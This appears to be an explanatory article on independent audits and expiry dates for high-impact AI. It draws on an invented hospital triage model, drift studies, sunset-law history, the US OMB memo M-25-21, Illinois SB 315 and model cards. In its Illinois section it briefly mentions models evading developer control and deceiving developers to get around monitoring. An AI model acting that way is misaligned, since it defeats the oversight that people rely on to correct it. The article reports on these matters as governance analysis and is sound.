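# Independent audit and expiry dates as conditions for deploying high-impact AI models

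## Why audit and expiry are proposed together

Independent audit and expiry dates are conditions that a company or regulator can attach to the use of an AI model able to do serious harm. An audit lets an outsider check what the developer claims about the model. Permission to use the model ends on its expiry date unless someone renews it. Both ideas are older than AI. Outside accountants have long checked company books, and from 1976 many US states set dates on which their agencies would close unless the legislature voted to keep them.

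*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is one detailed proposal to apply both audit and expiry to AI. It calls for outside auditors with access to confidential information to check the safety claims of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and for each finding to lapse once the facts behind it change. The lapse applies to the certificate, so the model has to stop only if someone has made the certificate a condition of using it, which is the further step at issue here.

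### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose a company sells a triage model to a hospital. When a patient arrives in the emergency department, a nurse enters their age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and the model estimates the probability that they will need intensive care within a day. Patients above 10 percent see a doctor at once and the rest wait. The developer tested the model on two years of the hospital's old records and reports that it missed 3 of every 100 patients who needed intensive care.

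A high-impact model is one whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people. A model can qualify because of how it is used or what it is capable of. A model that scores how urgently patients need care may be simple software, but a score that is too low can leave a very sick person waiting. A general-purpose model that could help an intruder shut down a power grid is also high-impact, even if every paying customer uses it to write emails.

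The hospital's deployment permission is a recorded decision by a company or a regulator that staff may use the model for stated purposes under stated conditions. Here it might cover one version of the model, for adults only, in one department, with the nurse free to overrule the score. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) treats this permission as a continuing state. A regulator can suspend or revoke it, for example after a serious incident or when the system changes beyond its approved scope.

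An audit path consists of the records, access rights and duties to respond that let an independent party check the claims behind a deployment without relying mostly on the company's own account. For the triage model, that would include a log of every score and the patient's later outcome, the right to run the model on cases the developer has never seen, and someone at the company who has to answer questions.

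A sunset clause ends a deployment permission on a set date or event unless someone actively renews it. The hospital's clause might end its permission on 31 December next year or on the day the developer ships a new version, whichever comes first. The event corresponds to a validity condition, which is a fact that must stay true for an audit finding or a permission to hold.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. For example, if a nursing home opens near a hospital that uses a model to score patients, the average patient gets older. Or the hospital might redesign its intake form so that the oxygen reading arrives twenty minutes late, and the model scores patients without it. Some shifts do no damage, but nobody can tell which ones from the original test results.

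### From evidence to a permission that ends

Permission to deploy a model rests on evidence. Nobody at the hospital can tell from the model's parameters whether it is safe, so the hospital relies on the claim that the model misses 3 patients in 100 and assumes that this figure will hold for future patients. Audit is proposed in case the claim was never true, and expiry in case it stops being true.

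The claim might never have been true, even if the developer was honest. The developer picks the test records, decides what counts as a miss, and gets paid if the figure looks good. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used data from an emergency department in Western Australia to build a model that predicts which patients will need admission. They counted patients transferred to other hospitals as admissions, because those patients take up beds too. Counting them as discharges, or leaving them out, would have made the model look better. The researchers had no product to sell, but a vendor would have a reason to choose one of the more flattering options and could defend that choice.

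Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also argue for outsiders because a close-knit team stops seeing its own mistakes. Government testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a weaker version of the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues concede that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, since the auditor may still hope for the next contract. The premise therefore supports independent checking only to the extent that the checker is independent of the developer.

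The claim that evidence goes out of date has more data to support it. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and find that people use it in new ways.

Changes to the model itself are the most obvious case. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four models audited in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk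 to about four fifths of its former size. The change was significant when all nine measured effects were tested together, but no single effect passed the strictest test alone, so it is less certain which biases changed. Facchini also found the elite-university preference in every model at every date, so the direction of a finding, though not its size, can evidently still hold after the model is replaced.

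Facchini calls the period during which an audit result stays accurate its temporal validity. That period can end even when nobody changes the model. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, with their parameters and decision thresholds unchanged. All four drifted from their validation results. For one, which estimated the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the emergency department and on the wards, the calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.69. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high predicted risks tend to be too high and low ones too low. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. Four systems in one organization can't establish a general rate of decay, and the study reports associations,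 so it doesn't prove that the data problems caused the decline. Still, its results make the redesigned intake form in the invented hospital look like an ordinary hazard.

The Australian admission model continued to rank patients well on later data, but its predictions of bed demand got worse. Williams and colleagues built it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, unchanged, on records from 2018 to 2023. The chance that it ranked a patient who needed admission above one who went home was 0.860 on the early data and averaged 0.875 on the later data. Its average error in predicting the hospital's daily bed needs rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. Part of that increase is surely an artifact, because models always look good on the data they learned from, as this one did on the early records. Still, a hospital that monitored only the ranking score would not have noticed that the bed predictions had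 worsened.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence behind a permission is out of date, the model should be checked again, but the permission doesn't necessarily have to end. A regulator could leave it in place and revoke it if a problem turns up, which is roughly what *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes. The case for a sunset clause depends on what happens if nobody acts, because the permission would then lapse instead of continuing.

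Suppose a nurse at the hospital suspects that the triage model scores elderly patients too low. Under an open-ended permission, she has to show that the model should stop. She needs the logs, which the hospital and the developer hold, someone to analyze them, and a committee willing to switch off a system around which the department has planned its shifts. If the analysis is inconclusive, or she takes a job elsewhere, the model keeps running. A sunset clause instead requires the hospital to show, by 31 December, that the model should continue. This gives the hospital a reason to examine the logs it holds, and the model stops if the results are inconclusive.

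*Sunset Laws* (Licata, 1977) described the same reversal in Colorado's law on state agencies. The law moved the burden of proof to an agency's advocates, and every obstacle in the legislative process now worked against keeping the agency. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* applies the point to powers that Congress grants a president, where a sunset provision replaces a presumption that the power continues with a presumption that it ends. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default rule, since a legislature may repeal a permanent law at any time. The default matters because legislating takes time and effort, so legislatures usually don't act.

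Aviation has a working version of this in DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools used in certifying aircraft. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that if a tool's operating environment changes, its qualification fails by default unless the applicant demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman contrasts this with the documents that organizations write to govern AI systems, which stay valid indefinitely because nobody wrote down when they should expire.

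Whether "off" is the right default depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that the triage model has become unsafe since the last check, *H* the harm of running an unsafe model until the next one, and *B* the benefit lost by switching off a model that was fine. With no further evidence, switching off is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If running an unsafe triage model is nine times as bad as losing a good one, the break-even chance is 1 in 10. For a model that recommends films, *H* is so small that the condition is practically never met, which is the main reason to limit sunset clauses to high-impact models. A sunset clause is harder to justify where people have nothing to fall back on, because *B* is then large. The hypothetical hospital can go back to nurses judging by eye, but some users of high-impact models have no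 equivalent.

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to renew, but it doesn't ensure that they decide well. Gersen notes that lawmakers may examine a renewal less closely than they examined the original law, and Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. If that carries over to AI, an expiry date needs to be paired with an audit that provides the information for the renewal decision.

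### What each combination predicts

The argument implies a different characteristic failure for each combination of the two conditions.

| | Sunset clause present | Sunset clause absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit present** | Failure between checks, or a weak check. The triage model goes wrong in March and the renewal is due in December, or the auditor misses the fault. A sound model may also lapse because the auditor is late. | Stale assurance. The audit was right about the version and the patients it covered. The hospital still cites it three years later, after both have changed. |
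| **Independent audit absent** | Renewal on the developer's word. Each December the developer submits the same kind of favorable test, with the same blind spot, and the hospital renews. | Undetected failure with no end date. A fault present on the first day, or one that develops later, persists until patients come to visible harm and someone traces it to the model. |

The two mixed cells show why people propose the conditions together. A hospital with an old audit and no deadline may well watch the model less carefully than a hospital that never had a certificate, because it has one to point to. If a hospital has a deadline but no auditor, its yearly decision is a formality based on figures that nobody outside the company has checked. The failures in the first cell remain even with both conditions, and shortening the interval between renewals reduces only some of them and has drawbacks.

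### Where the two ideas come from

In financial auditing, an outside auditor reads a company's private books and publishes a conclusion that investors can rely on without seeing the books. Each audit opinion covers one set of accounts, so a listed company needs a new one every year. A one-off audit of an AI model has no such schedule, so the sunset clause has to provide one. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) dates standards for auditing IT systems at least to the 1990s and treats the safety testing of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as a continuation of that tradition.

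Laws with an end date are older still. According to Gersen, by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal. The modern version grew out of a worry that industries would capture their regulators. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency close within ten years, before this could happen. Roosevelt laughed at the idea and did not act on it. In 1972 Congress limited federal advisory committees to two years unless renewed, and more than 700 were ended or merged in the first 28 months, according to a count cited by the Nevada Legislature.

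The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, turned the idea into a general law, which the governor signed on April 22, 1976. It scheduled 39 regulatory boards and commissions for termination over six years. Each had to show at a hearing that the public needed it, and the legislature could then extend it for another six years. An agency that got no extension had one year to close its affairs and keep arguing for its survival. Licata credits the word "sunset" to Craig Barnes, a Denver lawyer. The political scientist Theodore Lowi gives a slightly different account in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, saying that Common Cause innocently took the idea from him and gave it a more quotable name. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, but 12 of them had stopped using it by 1990, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002).

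Sunset laws have typically combined expiry with review. McMurtry identifies their two basic components as a threat of termination that forces action and a framework for systematically evaluating past performance. In Colorado, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, a state office still reviews each agency before its termination date, and the legislature must pass a bill to continue it. That office belongs to the same state government as the agencies it reviews, so the AI proposals, which require third-party review, call for more independence than the sunset laws did.

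### The main objections

Audits and renewals cost money, and the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, warns that further costs could slow the adoption of medical AI, which is already expensive to develop and bring into compliance. Audits can also become box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and renewals can become routine, as Licata feared they would in the legislatures. If an approval lapses, people can lose a working product they depend on. The European Commission has a similar concern. Its December 2025 proposal, whose aims include preventing supply shortages, would generally replace the five-year limit on medical device certificates with periodic reviews, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

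## Deciding which models are covered and what the law requires

A rule that makes audit and expiry conditions of deployment has to specify which models it covers. Some rules cover models based on their use, which would include the hospital's triage model, however small and cheap to train it is. Others use the amount of computation spent on training, often combined with the developer's revenue, and would exclude the triage model.

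### Lines drawn by use

The US government applies a use-based rule to itself. Under M-25-21, a memo that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. This applies even if a human oversees the decision, and however simple the system is. The memo also lists fifteen kinds of purpose for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and running safety-critical parts of infrastructure. Patient diagnosis and risk assessment are also listed, so a federal hospital that used the triage model would start from the presumption that the rules apply. The intelligence agencies are exempt.

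An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to its chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The officer can reverse that finding at any time. Agencies ruled out 110 uses this way in their 2025 inventories, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a report from the government technology news site FedScoop. That is about one for every four uses they labeled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies had argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

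The triage model illustrates her point. Nurses can overrule the score, so a hospital that wanted to avoid the rules could say that the nurse's judgment is the principal basis for the decision and the score is one input among several. Whether that is true depends on how often nurses overrule the score, which can only be known from the logs. If they overrule one score in 200, the model is in effect making the decision.

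Federal hiring may be a real example of a use that the test wrongly excludes. Pre-employment screening is on the memo's list, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If a tool that ranks applicants counts as support, the extra checks don't apply to it, even though nobody may read the lowest-ranked applications.

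The list can also be too broad. It covers control of access to government facilities, so a camera system that opens the gate of a staff parking lot is presumed high-impact, even if the worst likely error leaves a driver waiting for a guard. Cases like this are a reason to keep a way to rebut the presumption. The listed purposes can also change. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that M-25-21 dropped some uses that the previous memo had listed, involving election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

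The memo leaves a larger gap for general-purpose models. If an agency uses one only to draft letters, the use is not high-impact, and the memo does not address whether someone else could use the same model to attack a power grid.

The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, and one entry, covering systems that triage patients in emergency care, matches the invented hospital almost exactly. It too exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. It lists sectors such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, and separately imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training exceeded a set amount of computation.

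### Lines drawn by compute and revenue

Illinois, California and New York regulate "frontier models". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, defines these as foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total.

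A compute threshold is attractive because the developer knows a model's training compute before release. A rule based on use requires predicting how people will use or misuse the model, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as difficult.

But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. The threshold excludes the triage model, and almost certainly the sepsis model whose calibration Kopanitsa saw decline. It also excludes a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which may be as capable as one slightly above the threshold. If developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, a fixed threshold will exclude more of the models it was meant to cover. But it includes a very large model that a company offers only for captioning photographs.

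The strictest requirements depend on a developer's revenue. In Illinois, only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford an auditor, but a poor way to identify dangerous models. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train a model as capable as any on the market without needing an audit.

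The final text of the Illinois act also doesn't expressly settle who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model. Under an earlier version, a company that modified someone else's frontier model counted as a developer if it met the definition itself, and the original developer was not responsible for the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted on May 21, deleted both provisions.

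### What Illinois requires

The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, so no company has yet been audited under it.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

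From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages these risks. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model is dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and how outside evaluators were involved in them.

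The yearly audit checks compliance with these duties. The auditor has to report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to implement the framework;
- the audit's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature.

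Nothing on this list requires the auditor to say whether a model is safe. The developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The audit is still useful, because a company that skipped a test it had promised would have to explain the omission in a published report. But the triage hospital would want much more, since it needs to know whether the model really misses only 3 patients in 100.

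Under the Act, the audit covers only Section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency reports and the audit duty itself. The duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15, and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but need not check whether it met the state's reporting deadlines. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations", and the law firm Cooley gives a similar description.

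The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor every year, so Brundage and colleagues' concern about auditors who hope for the next contract still applies in full.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those offices ask for the report, the act again grants them access "with redactions". The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier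 model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports, according to Levi and colleagues. The act's narrow definition of an incident covers injuries that follow from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a frontier model gives one patient fatal medical advice, the developer generally does not have to report it under this act.

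The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and nobody else can sue under the act. For the smallest company that must have an audit, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, so a bad audit report could lead to a fine for the conduct it describes. But nothing in the act stops a model from running because its audit is bad or missing.

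The act does require developers to file a disclosure statement that expires. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement, which it must renew every year and whenever the model changes owner or the reported information materially changes. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day. The renewal rule resembles a sunset clause, but the statement mainly gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could renew it on time every year without submitting any evidence about safety.

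### Other laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in amended form on January 1, 2027, use the same compute and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for audits in both states, but the provisions did not survive. Developers in both states publish their frameworks and risk assessments, and the state can penalize them for breaking the rules. New York also requires large developers to file and renew a disclosure statement like the one in Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

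*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. The report calls this a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The argument is persuasive for a state that doesn't yet know what to require, but it is a weaker reason to leave out independent audits, because they also produce evidence, including some that a company's own disclosures can't supply.

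Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. It addresses the quality of audits but would not require anyone to have one. SB 813, as drafted that year, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries. A developer that lost its certificate could keep selling the model but would have less protection in court, which might matter more to a large company than a $1 million fine.

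Some laws abroad require checks before deployment. In Vietnam, according to Cooley, high-risk systems must go through conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes. Of the laws compared here, this comes closest to combining audit with expiry, because a significant change in effect ends the validity of the earlier checks. The EU's AI Act also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the assessment itself.

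### Federal agencies after the April 2026 deadline

Unlike the Illinois act, M-25-21 provides a way to stop the use of a system. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put minimum practices in place for every high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. If a use does not meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality."

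The memo requires little independent scrutiny. Someone who took no part in developing the system has to review the impact assessment, but that person works for the same agency. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may send test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results. Agencies must schedule reassessments and repeat them after significant modifications, but a compliant use has no end date. The memo's one real sunset clause closes the government's council of chief AI officers after five years unless OMB's director extends it.

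An agency has two ways to keep running a high-impact system that lacks some of the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Otherwise, the chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. The yearly certification resembles an expiry date, but the memo doesn't state that a waiver lapses if the officer fails to certify it.

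FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* shows that the duty to stop had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the practices for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help in reviewing colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The State Department retired one use that it had been piloting.

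Other agencies missed requirements but kept using their AI. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. Under the memo, both agencies should have stopped using the AI or obtained a waiver.

Agencies removed several uses from the high-impact category by relabeling them. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant doesn't seem to need the same treatment as a medical device. But the agencies made them around a deadline after which high-impact uses had to comply fully or shut down,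 and no outsider reviewed them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which reports more AI uses than any other agency, had four uses under the stricter rules in 2024. FedScoop found that none of the four is listed as high-impact in the department's later inventory.

Waivers have been rare so far. The Department of Energy has one, in which its chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

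The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories when FedScoop checked in April. Homeland Security's AI uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department posted its inventory in July, more than three months late, according to FedScoop (2026). FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that in October the department issued a new AI directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even for uses the directive prohibits. An internal directive presumably can't loosen OMB's own conditions for a waiver, but this one lets a single official waive the department's additional rules.

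The table compares the consequences under each set of rules.

| Rule | Outside audit | If the required check is missing | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US agencies) | None; a reviewer inside the agency | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it is a pilot or has a waiver | No permission; the officer must recertify waivers each year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, for large developers | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | A disclosure statement about the company |
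| California SB 53 | None | No audit to miss | No permission |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No audit to miss | A disclosure statement about the company |
| Vietnam's AI law | For high-risk systems | The system is not ready for lawful deployment | The earlier checks, after a significant change |

M-25-21 has the strongest sanction among the US rules and the weakest outside check, and Illinois has the reverse. An agency that decides both whether a system is covered and whether it complies can avoid the sanction without breaking any rule. This is a reason to have an outsider check the coverage decision as well as the system.

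### Objections from industry and Washington

The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as adding to a patchwork of state rules. A developer offers the same model in every state and can't easily vary it, so each new law adds duties for that model.

The patchwork of state laws may be more uniform than the word suggests. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three states share definitions, thresholds and most duties, which amounts to a de facto national standard. A company can handle the remaining differences, such as incident deadlines and the audit itself, by meeting the strictest rule. But if every large developer has an audit because Illinois requires one, then Illinois has made policy for the whole country, which is what supporters of federal preemption object to.

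Pritzker replied that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but have so far been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The act lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided that it is substantially equivalent and requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could still override the act with a law that doesn't require audits.

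It is also unclear whether anyone can do the audits. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Center for Democracy and Technology calls assessing AI systems effectively an open technical and policy challenge. Illinois avoids part of this difficulty by requiring audits of compliance, which is easier to establish than safety. The start date also leaves time to prepare, with roughly a year and a half between the bill's passage and the first audits, according to MultiState.

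Companies worry about what an audit will reveal. Cooley warns that a report could guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, because it records gaps between a company's policies and its practices. Audits are largely meant to find those gaps, and the act already lets companies redact trade secrets and exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. The worry could still weaken the audits. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before the first audit, and a company that routes its most worrying findings through its lawyers may then dispute the auditor's right to see them.

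## Documenting the model and repeating its tests

An auditor can check a claim only if it is written down precisely enough to be proved wrong. For example, "The triage model misses 3 patients in 100" is too vague because it doesn't specify which version was tested, on which patients, or what counts as a miss. Before an audit can begin, the developer and the hospital need a record that specifies these things in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

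### What the record must hold

The record should contain:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it, with an archived copy;
- the intended uses and the excluded ones;
- the test data, including where and when the cases arose, who decided the right answers, and whether the model also trained on any of them;
- the test settings, such as the decision threshold, or a language model's prompt, tools and number of tries;
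- the results for each subgroup, with the number of cases;
- known failures;
- a change log that covers the threshold and the data feeds as well as the model;
- a decision log showing who approved what, on what evidence, and who objected.

The archived copy matters because a version number is useless once the version has gone, as Facchini found with three of four language models.

Test settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simple questions at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. On their strictest measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 percent at its highest effort and 74.3 percent at low effort. If a company tests a model at the highest effort but sells it at low effort, the reported score is accurate but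 doesn't apply to the version its customers use.

A model can perform well overall but much worse for some groups of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version of a widely used sepsis model on 198,494 patient encounters in Massachusetts. The test measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without (0.5 is no better than guessing). Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 0.74 for patients in the most urgent triage category and 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About 68 percent of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, most of whom were presumably easy to rank low, which would raise the overall figure. A hospital that wants help with its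 sickest patients should look at the lower figures.

The decision log can show why the hospital set its threshold at 10 percent and whether anyone warned against it, which test results can't. It is also the item developers are most likely to think of as bureaucracy. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few evaluation methods cover both how an organization built a system and what the system does. Their prototype adds structured interviews with everyone from managers to end users. They have tried it on only two systems and discussed it with six experts, so there is little evidence yet that it finds problems a good test would miss. Bogen (2025) recommends in *Assessing AI* that evaluators define acceptable results before they run a test. An auditor can confirm that they did so only if someone recorded the date, as a dated log does.

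### A card for the triage model

A model card is a short document containing the main parts of this record. The one below is for the invented hospital, and all its figures are invented too. The right-hand column adds validity conditions, which model cards don't usually have.

| Field | Entry | Validity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Triage 2.3, released March 4; archived copy at the hospital | No new version |
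| Intended use | Ranking adults on arrival in one emergency department | Nurses can still overrule the score |
| Excluded uses | Children; deciding whom to send home | No such uses in the log |
| Test data | 80,000 visits over two years; 800 patients entered intensive care or died within 24 hours | Patients aged 80 or over make up less than 15 percent of visits (12 percent in the test) |
| Settings | A score above 10 percent means a doctor at once | Same threshold |
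| Overall result | Missed 24 of the 800 (3.0 percent); flagged 9,700 visits, 776 of them correctly | Miss rate stays below 5 percent |
| Results by age | Missed 6 of 380 aged 18–64, 7 of 260 aged 65–79, and 11 of 160 aged 80 or over | Miss rate for the oldest group stays below 10 percent |
| Known failure | Missed 6 of 40 patients who had no oxygen reading | At least 95 percent of patients have a reading when the model scores them |
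| Last change and decision | March 4: threshold cut from 15 to 10 percent; head of department approved, head nurse objected that queues would grow | Staff log every change within a week |

The overall miss rate is 3 percent, but for patients aged 80 or over it is 6.9 percent, more than four times the rate for the youngest group. This supports the nurse who suspected that the model scores elderly patients too low, although with only 160 patients in this group, the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 12 percent. The hospital can also use the breakdown to predict how a change in its patients would affect the overall miss rate. The oldest group makes up a fifth of the patients who need intensive care. If a new nursing home doubled that share and the rates within each age group stayed the same, the overall miss rate would rise to about 4 percent with no change to the model.

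A validity condition is useful only if someone can tell when it fails, so each one refers to something the hospital can count or look up. "The patient population remains similar" would not qualify. Monitoring these conditions after deployment is a separate job.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, results broken down by group, and caveats. They filled in example cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores the toxicity of comments. Each model did one narrow job, so a page or two could cover the model.

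A general-purpose model is hard to describe in a page or two, and users also interact with the filters, instructions and tools that the company adds to it. Developers therefore moved to system cards, which cover the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and similarly long documents now accompany most major releases from the leading American companies. They contain far more testing than the early cards did, but the developer still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results.

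The largest study of ordinary model cards is now mainly of historical interest. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although auditors most need the last two. Many of the cards came from hobbyists and small teams, so they are weak evidence about large companies.

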